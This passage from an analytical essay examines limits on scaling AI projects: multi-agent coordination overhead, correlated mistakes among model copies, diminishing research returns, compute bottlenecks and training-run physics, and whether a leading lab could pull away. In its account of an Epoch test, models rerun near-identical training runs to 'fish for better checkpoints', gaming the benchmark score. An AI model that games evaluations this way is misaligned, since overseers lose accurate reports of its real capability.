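If everyone communicates only with one coordinator, a team of 1,000 needs just 999 links. But if each link takes 1% of the coordinator's time, the coordinator can handle only 100 workers. A hierarchy divides this work among many managers. If every manager has ten subordinates, then one head, 10 senior managers, 100 junior managers and 1,000 workers have 1,110 links between them, and nobody has more than 11. But 111 members manage instead of producing, and messages travel further, since two workers in different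 branches can be six links apart. A hierarchy therefore removes much of Brooks's problem but introduces Williamson's control loss.

AI agents read and write much faster than people, so each link between agents takes less time to maintain and the best team size is larger. But there is still a best size if every agent has to keep up with every other.

### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In the first, the agents had no contact and the system simply joined their answers together. In the second, a hub assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated with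 each other directly. The fourth combined a hub with some direct messages between agents. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two sets of tasks were run, which left 260 combinations of model, team and task.

Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, which averaged 4,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table shows average success rates across the models.

| Task | One agent | Team with a hub | Team without contact |
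|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could look at regulation and news, a second at company filings and a third at operations, and the hub then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from raw materials, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used much of its budget on messages about the job.

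Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead remained.

This threshold is a rough guide at best. One agent completed 63% of the office tasks, yet a team that debated did slightly better, at 66%. On the command-line tasks, one agent was well below the threshold, and a hub still made results worse. The financial and Minecraft tasks also differ in how easily they divide, and with only six sets of tasks it is hard to separate the effect of that difference from the effect of how well one agent does. Kim and colleagues used a regression to test whether extra agents help less when one agent is already good, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for the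 small number of task sets. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of cases on the software and command-line tasks, but calls it a "practical selection rule" and not a universal principle.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair, because a single agent could also use extra computing power to think for longer. But three workers who share 4,800 tokens have 1,600 each, or roughly 1,200 words, in which to think, use their tools and talk to each other. A project usually adds agents to spend more computing power on a job, not to divide a small fixed amount among them.

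The hub didn't reduce communication in these teams. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a debating team 26.1 and a team with a hub 27.7. Three workers have three links whether they all talk to each other or only to a hub. The hub did help with checking, as agents contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases with a hub, compared with 16.8% when they had no contact.

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns that teams of different sizes took. On this curve, doubling a team's size multiplies its turns by about 3.3, and the predicted number for ten agents is 157. The curve combines data from different kinds of teams, so it is weak evidence about much larger ones. Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents directly, up to nine, with two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

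*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) also reports that models that do well alone often do worse when they have to collaborate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two coding models working together performed worse than one alone.

### The best size for a team

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight agents, all running the same model. The agents took turns speaking for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far before speaking. The first agent then gave the team's answer. The models were small and large versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. Most questions came from a standard multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

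Teams of the small models got worse with each added agent, while teams of the large models often improved at first and then declined. In one test on abstract algebra, Qwen's score rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. Li and colleagues padded the conversations with meaningless text to make them equally long for every team, so length alone cannot explain the decline. But they used only 17 questions per subject and ran each test three times, so the rise was six more correct answers out of 51 and the fall was four fewer.

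In the transcripts for a philosophy question, teams of four or five agents filled the conversation with apologies and praise, and some introduced a different concept that confused the discussion. This may explain their lower scores. The score partly recovered with eight agents because so many of them repeated the usual answer, which Li and colleagues don't count as better teamwork.

Li and colleagues' finding on how much agents must read is more solid, since it follows from the design. A team of n agents sends 3n messages in three rounds. Each message requires reading all the earlier ones, so the total is 3n(3n − 1)/2 readings, which is Brooks's formula applied to messages instead of people. Four agents need 66 readings and eight need 276, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the reading. Li and colleagues also tried a debate system that chose which agent should speak next. It scored 75%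 on algebra with four or five agents, but 50% with six.

Software projects are closer to what Brooks had in mind. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of one to 32 agents on writing eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. For most of the applications, teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent.

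Lower token use per agent doesn't make eight the most productive team size. Suppose one agent uses 8,000 tokens to write an application, while eight agents use 5,000 each. Use per agent falls by more than a third, but the total rises to 40,000 tokens. Total use also kept rising as teams grew in the experiment, and Wu and colleagues did not report whether the larger teams wrote better software.

They then tested a structure Brooks had recommended, modelled on a surgical team. A coordinator divides the job among specialists, who contact each other directly only when their parts depend on one another. Across five applications, this team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system that also gives agents fixed roles. The team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so its better results may be due as much to the extra tokens as to the structure.

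The surgical team's advantage almost disappeared when it was measured against Claude Code, a coding agent used as the single-agent comparison. The team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, with nearly the same number of tokens. The team took about a third longer on average, but most of the delay came from one of the five applications. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the hub would let the team grow beyond eight agents, as Brooks's formula suggests it might.

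### Copies that make the same mistake

Even without any communication overhead, a hundred copies of a model might be little better than one at checking a result, because they may all make the same mistakes. If three human inspectors each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one fault in 1,000. But if every copy of a model misses the same 10% of faults, the copies will still miss 10% together, however many there are.

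Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure where they fall. They name the effect after the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling together each pull less hard than they do alone. If ρ measures how similar the agents' answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then N agents are worth this many independent ones:

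N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under two. Bertalanič and Fortuna also let the similarity ρ fall as the number of agents N grows, by setting ρ = cN^(−β). If β is zero, the similarity is constant and the team can never be worth more than 1/c agents. If β is between zero and one, each new agent adds something, but less than the one before.

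They fitted this formula to teams of up to 30 agents, mostly running Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. On arithmetic word problems, agents that debated had c = 0.57 and β = 0.014. For 30 agents, N^(−β) is 0.95, so the team was worth 30 / (1 + 0.57 × 29 × 0.95), or about 1.8. When agents saw only their own earlier answers, c was 0.34 and β was 0.252, and 30 agents were worth 5.8. If the pattern held at 1,000 agents, which nobody has checked, a team that debated would be worth 1.9, and a team whose agents saw only their own answers would be worth about 17.

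Debate made the agents agree, but it did not make them more accurate than reconsidering their answers alone. On these problems, teams that debated got 16.4 percentage points more right than a single agent, while teams whose members only reconsidered their own answers gained 18.2 points. In another version, agents saw answers to unrelated questions, and the variety of their answers was almost the same as when they reconsidered alone. The improvement therefore seems to come from reconsidering, not from anything the other agents contribute.

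Agreement isn't always a problem, since agents that all answer correctly will agree. This complicates the finding that stronger models had lower ceilings. On the word problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen had a c of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Five copies of a reasoning model that scored 87% alone were worth only 1.02 agents after debating a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Some of that similarity must come from correct answers. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether agents tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, and by that measure every kind of team still had a fixed ceiling.

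People also share mistakes, especially if they had the same teachers. Copies of a model probably share more because they have the same weights, but Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test groups of people on these questions. When they mixed Qwen with models from the Llama and Ministral families, the ceiling rose from 1.8 to 2.9 agents on the word problems and from 1.2 to 1.9 on the hard multiple-choice questions.

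Mixing models can lower a team's performance if some are weaker. In a small test by Kim and colleagues on web research, mixed teams with a hub scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only their stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. The problem would be acute for a project far ahead of its rivals, because every other model it could buy would be worse. It could train several different models of its own, but it would have to pay for several training runs.

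Shared mistakes matter less when copies do separate jobs instead of checking each other. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of making a £1 million mistake on a given day. The expected daily loss is £10 million whether or not the mistakes are related. If they are unrelated, the project will almost always lose £20 million or less. If all the copies fail together, it will lose nothing on 99 days out of 100 and £1 billion on the other. Shared mistakes would therefore give a larger project much worse bad days without raising its average costs.

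### Teams of hundreds

Laboratories have run much larger teams than these experiments did. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found an unknown enzyme system next to a pattern of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that researchers prompted around 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the search took 21 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, a single agent would have needed more than two years.

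If every pair of those agents had needed to talk, there would have been 450,775 links. A search like this needs hardly any, because an agent can examine one stretch of DNA without knowing what the others have found. It also needs only one agent to succeed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that a single agent noticed the repeats by eye. The discovery would have been just as good if the other agents had found nothing. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, one missing step ruined the whole attempt.

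The agents may also have had help knowing where to look. A University of Copenhagen scientist said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic says that Claude made the discovery autonomously, with only high-level direction from its scientists. Even if that is right, the search shows that 950 agents can work through many separate pieces, but it gives little evidence of how they would manage a job whose pieces depend on each other.

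Large computer programs are harder to divide. In January 2026 the software company Cursor described its attempts to run hundreds of agents on a single program. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then had some agents plan the work and others carry out the tasks without communicating with each other. It also tried having one agent check and combine the other agents' work, but dropped this because it created a bottleneck. The reorganised agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Outside programmers soon complained that the published code would not compile, so the line count is a poor measure of what the agents achieved.

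A smaller team shows more clearly that programming is easier to divide when each agent has a different bug to fix. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Early on, the compiler failed many small tests, and each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile Linux, a huge operating system, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no faster than one. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of Linux and the new one for a random selection of files, so that different agents found different bugs.

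Both companies had to redesign the work before more agents helped, and in Carlini's case a human found the solution. That solution depended on having a finished compiler to compare against, which a project inventing something new would not have.

Li and colleagues describe experiments by Qian and colleagues in which each agent passed its work only to the next agents in a network. Performance rose and then levelled off as the teams grew to hundreds or thousands of agents. Limiting the links between agents therefore seems to prevent the decline that Li and colleagues saw with eight agents, but it doesn't make every additional agent useful.

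### Whether better models need less coordination

Most of the controlled studies used small teams, short tasks and models well behind the best of late 2026. Better models might coordinate with less overhead or might need less help, and the studies give more support to the second possibility. Kim and colleagues found that teams added less when a single agent was already good, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller best team size than a weaker model. But Li and colleagues' small models could not use teammates at all, so a model needs some ability before it can benefit from a team.

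None of these studies tracks how the overhead of a link between agents changes from one generation of models to the next. Kim and colleagues suggest it could fall if agents shared their internal representations directly, as in Patel's scenario. Better rules would also help. In the experiments where some agents refused to share information, Yadav and colleagues found that explicit protocols roughly doubled the output of models that were willing to cooperate but bad at it.

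A more capable agent also reduces the number of links by doing more of the job itself. If one new agent can replace ten old ones, a job that needed 100 agents needs only ten, and the number of links falls from 4,950 to 45. The project could then take on jobs ten times as large, which would again require 100 agents and 4,950 links. Tests on fixed tasks don't show how teams perform on these larger jobs. Ten agents don't help with a task that one can finish quickly, just as ten engineers wouldn't help with a bug that one can fix in an hour. A useful test would give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents a job too large for any single agent to finish in time, with enough computing power for each team.

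An AI project can keep growing even if adding agents to a single team stops helping. A company that answers questions for a million customers can give each customer a separate agent. Because those agents do not need to communicate, the company could grow to many times its present size with almost no extra coordination. Limits on team size matter for work that has to be combined into one product, such as a new chip or a new model. If 1,000 agents can design a chip no faster than 50, a project with 1,000 agents could work on 20 chips at once, but it would not finish the first one any sooner than a rival with 50.

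## Diminishing returns to a larger research effort

A project whose agents coordinated perfectly could still gain little from adding more of them. Suppose a laboratory wants a better battery material, and its chemists rank 1,000 candidates from most to least promising. Ten chemists can test the top ten in the first week. A hundred could test the top hundred, but most of them would be working on weaker candidates. Reorganising the laboratory would not help, because the problem does not come from miscommunication or shirking. For a project seeking dominance, such diminishing returns matter most in research, because research determines how far its models are ahead of its rivals'.

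### How new ideas depend on effort

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

Ȧ = θ × E^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas so far, Ȧ is the rate at which it grows, E is research effort and θ is a constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI, measuring A by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level. On one such measure, better methods had cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 700-fold by 2026.

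The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Two teams may try the same thing, or an extra experiment may only confirm what others have already shown. If λ is 1, ten times the effort produces new ideas ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, ten times the effort produces them about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5), and it takes a hundred times the effort to go ten times as fast. An AI project could avoid some duplication by giving every agent a record of all past experiments. But copies of one model make similar mistakes, and they may also tend to think of the same experiments.

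The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. They can help, as the microscope helped biologists, but they also use up the easy ideas. If φ is above zero, they help more than they hinder. But unless φ is at least 1, researchers have to keep increasing their effort to double A as quickly as they did last time.

An AI project could greatly increase its research effort by using AI systems as researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run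 than today's models, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all those chips for research.

If a project replaced 2,000 human researchers with those 20 million, its research effort would grow 10,000-fold and, at λ = 0.5, its pace would grow 100-fold. Duplication would waste 99% of the added effort, but the speedup would still transform the laboratory. Duplication would limit the project much more if something else, such as chips for experiments, were also scarce.

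### Moore's law and its researchers

The main historical evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, around 35% a year, stayed roughly steady from the early 1970s to 2014. To measure the research effort behind it, Bloom and his co-authors divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, the industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to achieve the same doubling.

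Transistor counts doubled more than 20 times over those years, so each doubling made the next about 14% harder. Research productivity fell much more steeply in the American economy as a whole. Bloom and his co-authors calculate that it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, as research effort rose 23-fold and productivity growth slowed.

The 18-fold figure reflects both duplicated work and the depletion of easy ideas. If λ was 0.5, 18 times as many researchers would have produced only 4.2 times as many ideas, even if ideas had stayed equally easy to find. In that case, ideas became only 4.2 times harder to find. Some of the spending probably also went on making chips cheaper or less power-hungry, which a transistor count does not measure.

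Moore's law is an odd example of a limit, since the industry kept up its pace for four decades by hiring more researchers. Human research staffs grow by a few per cent a year. A project that could add AI agents as fast as it could add chips might keep up its pace despite a much steeper rise in difficulty, at least for a while.

### Waiting for experiments

Extra workers can't speed up steps that have to happen one after another. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about machines with several processors. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, N workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of:

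1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s at 5%, 20 workers are 10.3 times as fast as one, and 1,000 workers are 19.6 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed 20 times, because adding workers doesn't shorten the 5%.

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips to finish training test models. Suppose an idea takes ten weeks to investigate, with six spent on planning, coding and analysis and four on training runs. Agents that did the six weeks' work ten times as fast would cut the total to 4.6 weeks, making the research 2.2 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would make it only 2.5 times as fast, because the training runs would still take four weeks.

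But the four weeks need not be fixed. If the agents used their extra thinking time to choose better experiments and avoided half the runs, the total would fall to 2.6 weeks. How many runs a project can avoid this way depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research. The table shows what σ implies for a project that adds researchers, human or AI, but no chips for experiments. It assumes that labour and computing matter equally at the start, and it leaves out duplication.

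| σ | Ten times the researchers | A hundred times | No limit on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effective effort | 35 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

The top and bottom rows correspond to two estimates from the same data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The strength of that response gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing good substitutes.

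The largest models also grew over those years, so a test that was close to full scale in 2016 was tiny by 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead of measuring raw computing power. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

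Neither estimate is strong. There were only 27 observations, and the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which the second version needs to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

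The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a case in which small experiments alone would have led researchers to greatly underestimate an improvement. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a training run of 10^15 operations, and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives a factor of 91.

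Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that needed substantial computing, the amount required doubled every year. But many needed little, and Barnett concluded that a cap on computing would not by itself slow progress dramatically. A laboratory with few chips could therefore still make some discoveries, though not all.

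### Measurements inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures do not measure improvements in the agents alone.

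Uneven success matters because of Amdahl's law. If agents did 46% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would be 1.9 times as fast. Automating another 5 percentage points would raise that only to 2.0, but going from 90% to 95% would raise it from 10 to 20. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar idea. It treats research as a set of tasks that all need doing, and assumes that better AI models shrink the share only humans can do. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones, until it ran short of something other than labour. That could be computing power for experiments, which the paper's model leaves out.

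Agents still seem to be bad at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently copied older techniques, and achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

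Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its reasoning as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch's researchers had to check every result by hand. If a human has to check everything, adding agents can't shorten the time the checking takes. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. They did better but still fell short of it, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too. The test covered a single discovery, and the models have been improving quickly.

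*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

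In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported seeing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

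Doubling progress takes much more than twice the labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. A model's ability depends on both its algorithms and the computing used to train it, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up easy ideas faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

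Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. Working faster does not lead people to duplicate each other's work, so the λ penalty for adding researchers does not apply in the same way to speeding them up. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration through hiring, no matter how many people it added.

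A survey at OpenAI suggests that coding agents have a much smaller effect than the twelvefold gain in staff reports. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its agents. If 60% of the staff with agents are worth as much as the whole staff without them, agents multiply labour by about 1.7. Someone who thought agents multiplied it by ten should be willing to give up 90%. The question was hypothetical, and people may value colleagues for things agents can't do, but the staff reports are no stronger as evidence.

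Extra experiments could account for part of the gap. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so σ is 1. Ten times the labour alone makes progress 3.5 times as fast, while ten times both makes it ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers sped up would have a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but that finding covers only the chips used to produce models, not those used to test ideas.

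Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates have typically been too high. Yet Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if finding a good algorithm takes many experiments. A rival with brilliant staff but few chips might then have plenty of ideas and be unable to tell which of them work.

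### Whether a leader pulls away

Duplication helps smaller rivals. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's effort makes discoveries at about a third of the leader's pace if both start from the same stock of ideas. The later gap depends on φ. If neither learns from the other and their efforts stay constant, the leader's stock of ideas tends towards 10^(λ/(1 − φ)) times the rival's. With λ still at 0.5, this ratio is 1.8 if φ is −1, because the leader reaches the hard ideas first, and 10 if φ is 0.5, because the leader's past discoveries help it more. For chips, the figures from Bloom and his co-authors imply a φ of about 0.8 if λ is 1, so a leader can gain a very large lead even when ideas are becoming harder to find.

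The lead could grow further once models do the research. If an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many agents, E rises in proportion to A, and Ȧ becomes proportional to A^(φ + λ). Progress accelerates without any new chips or staff if φ + λ is greater than 1. With λ at 0.5, this holds for a φ of 0.7 but not 0.3. Whitfill and Wu show that this condition applies only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the chips available for experiments limit effort, and φ alone would have to exceed 1. They find that fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have produced the same acceleration.

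Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such an acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and a 15% gain to 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold may not be far off.

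Even self-sustaining acceleration need not lengthen a lead measured in months, because a rival that follows the same path six months behind stays six months behind. But faster progress makes the gap in efficiency larger. With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.4 times ahead if efficiency doubles every year, and ten times ahead if it rises a hundredfold every year. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". For that to happen, the leader would have to use its better models to do something its rival could not undo six months later, such as buying up most of the available chips.

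The leading companies were still close together in October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. In cybersecurity, the best model that anyone could download was six to seven months behind. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if rivals all sped up together or learned each other's methods.

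A shortage of chips for experiments would slow every laboratory, but it would limit a project that grows only by adding agents much more than one that can also buy chips. In Greenblatt's formula, a project with ten times the labour and ten times the chips makes progress ten times as fast, apart from any loss to duplication.

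## Physical and engineering limits on a single AI system

A project that buys ten times as many chips can run ten times as many separate experiments, but it may not finish one training run ten times as fast. The chips in a training run all work on the same model and have to keep exchanging results. These exchanges take up a larger share of the time as the number of chips grows, as communication does in Brooks's software teams when people are added.

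In each training step, the model predicts every next word in a set of texts, and the chips calculate how to change its weights to improve the predictions. The number of tokens in the set is the *batch size*, often several million. The next step starts from the changed weights, so it can't begin until this one ends.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. A trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would fill 25 chips. Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work:

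- **By data.** Groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and read different texts. At the end of the step they average the changes they have calculated, which keeps the copies identical.
- **By layer.** A model has perhaps a hundred layers, which process the text one after another. Each group of chips holds a few layers and passes its output to the next group, as on an assembly line.
- **Within layers.** Most of a layer's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each chip holds part of a table and works out part of the answer, and the chips combine the parts before the next layer starts.

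If a batch moves through the assembly line in one piece, nine of the ten groups of chips are idle at any moment. Splitting the batch into 90 pieces cuts the idle time to about 9%, and better schedules can remove the rest. But small pieces use the chips less efficiently, because chips calculate much faster than they fetch numbers from memory.

### Moving data

*Bandwidth* is how much data a connection can carry per second, and *latency* is how long a message takes to arrive. A container ship full of hard drives has very high bandwidth but a latency of weeks.

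*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gave the first full estimate of how data movement limits training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 multiplications a second but can read only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so it has to use each byte about 300 times to run at full speed. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ multiplications and moves about 3n² bytes, at one byte per number, so each byte gets used n/3 times. The matrices therefore need about 900 rows. If eight chips split a multiplication of that size by halving every dimension, each chip works on matrices of 450 rows and is idle half the time, waiting for data from its memory.

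The connections between chips are slower still. In a cluster of 4,088 H100s described by the AI company Imbue, each chip could receive 400 gigabits a second over the network, about 1/67 of the rate at which it could read from its own memory.

Averaging the changes also takes a fixed time, because each chip has to receive about two numbers for every weight it holds, whether there are ten copies of the model or a thousand. If averaging takes up a tenth of each step, Amdahl's law implies that ten times as many copies sharing the same batch make the step only 5.3 times as fast. Engineers can offset some of this delay by having the chips calculate and send data at the same time. They can also give each copy more text to process, but that makes the batch larger.

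### Steps that have to happen in order

The texts in a batch are a sample, like the people in an opinion poll. A larger sample gives a better idea of how to change the weights, but beyond some size the extra accuracy hardly matters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research for the improvement in each step:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit/b)

Here b is the batch size, ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and b_crit is the *critical batch size*. If b_crit is 4 million tokens, a batch of that size achieves 50% of the maximum improvement and a batch of 40 million achieves 91%, so ten times the work per step yields 1.8 times the progress.

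A training run on much more text therefore needs more steps, and each step has a minimum duration. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, each of 100 layers needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 400 sequential operations in total. Delays within and between chips make each operation take at least 9 microseconds, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, they would cover 8.8 quadrillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 440 trillion weights, using about 2 × 10^31 operations. A larger run could not finish in three months, however many chips it used.

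Chips become less efficient long before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated clusters of H100s and searched for the best way to divide each run among the chips. Once a run reached about 2 × 10^28 operations, each chip fell below 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. Adding chips still helps beyond that point, but ten times as many chips typically provide only about five times the computing. The table shows how far various improvements would move the threshold.

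| Assumption | Largest efficient three-month run, in operations |
|---|---|
| H100s with their usual network | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| All chips linked as fast as chips in one server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Usual network, but critical batch size grows much faster with scale | 3 × 10^33 |

The range is wide because the result depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the usable batch size quadruples the largest possible run. Money may well run out before a run reaches this limit, since 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

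### What has changed since 2024

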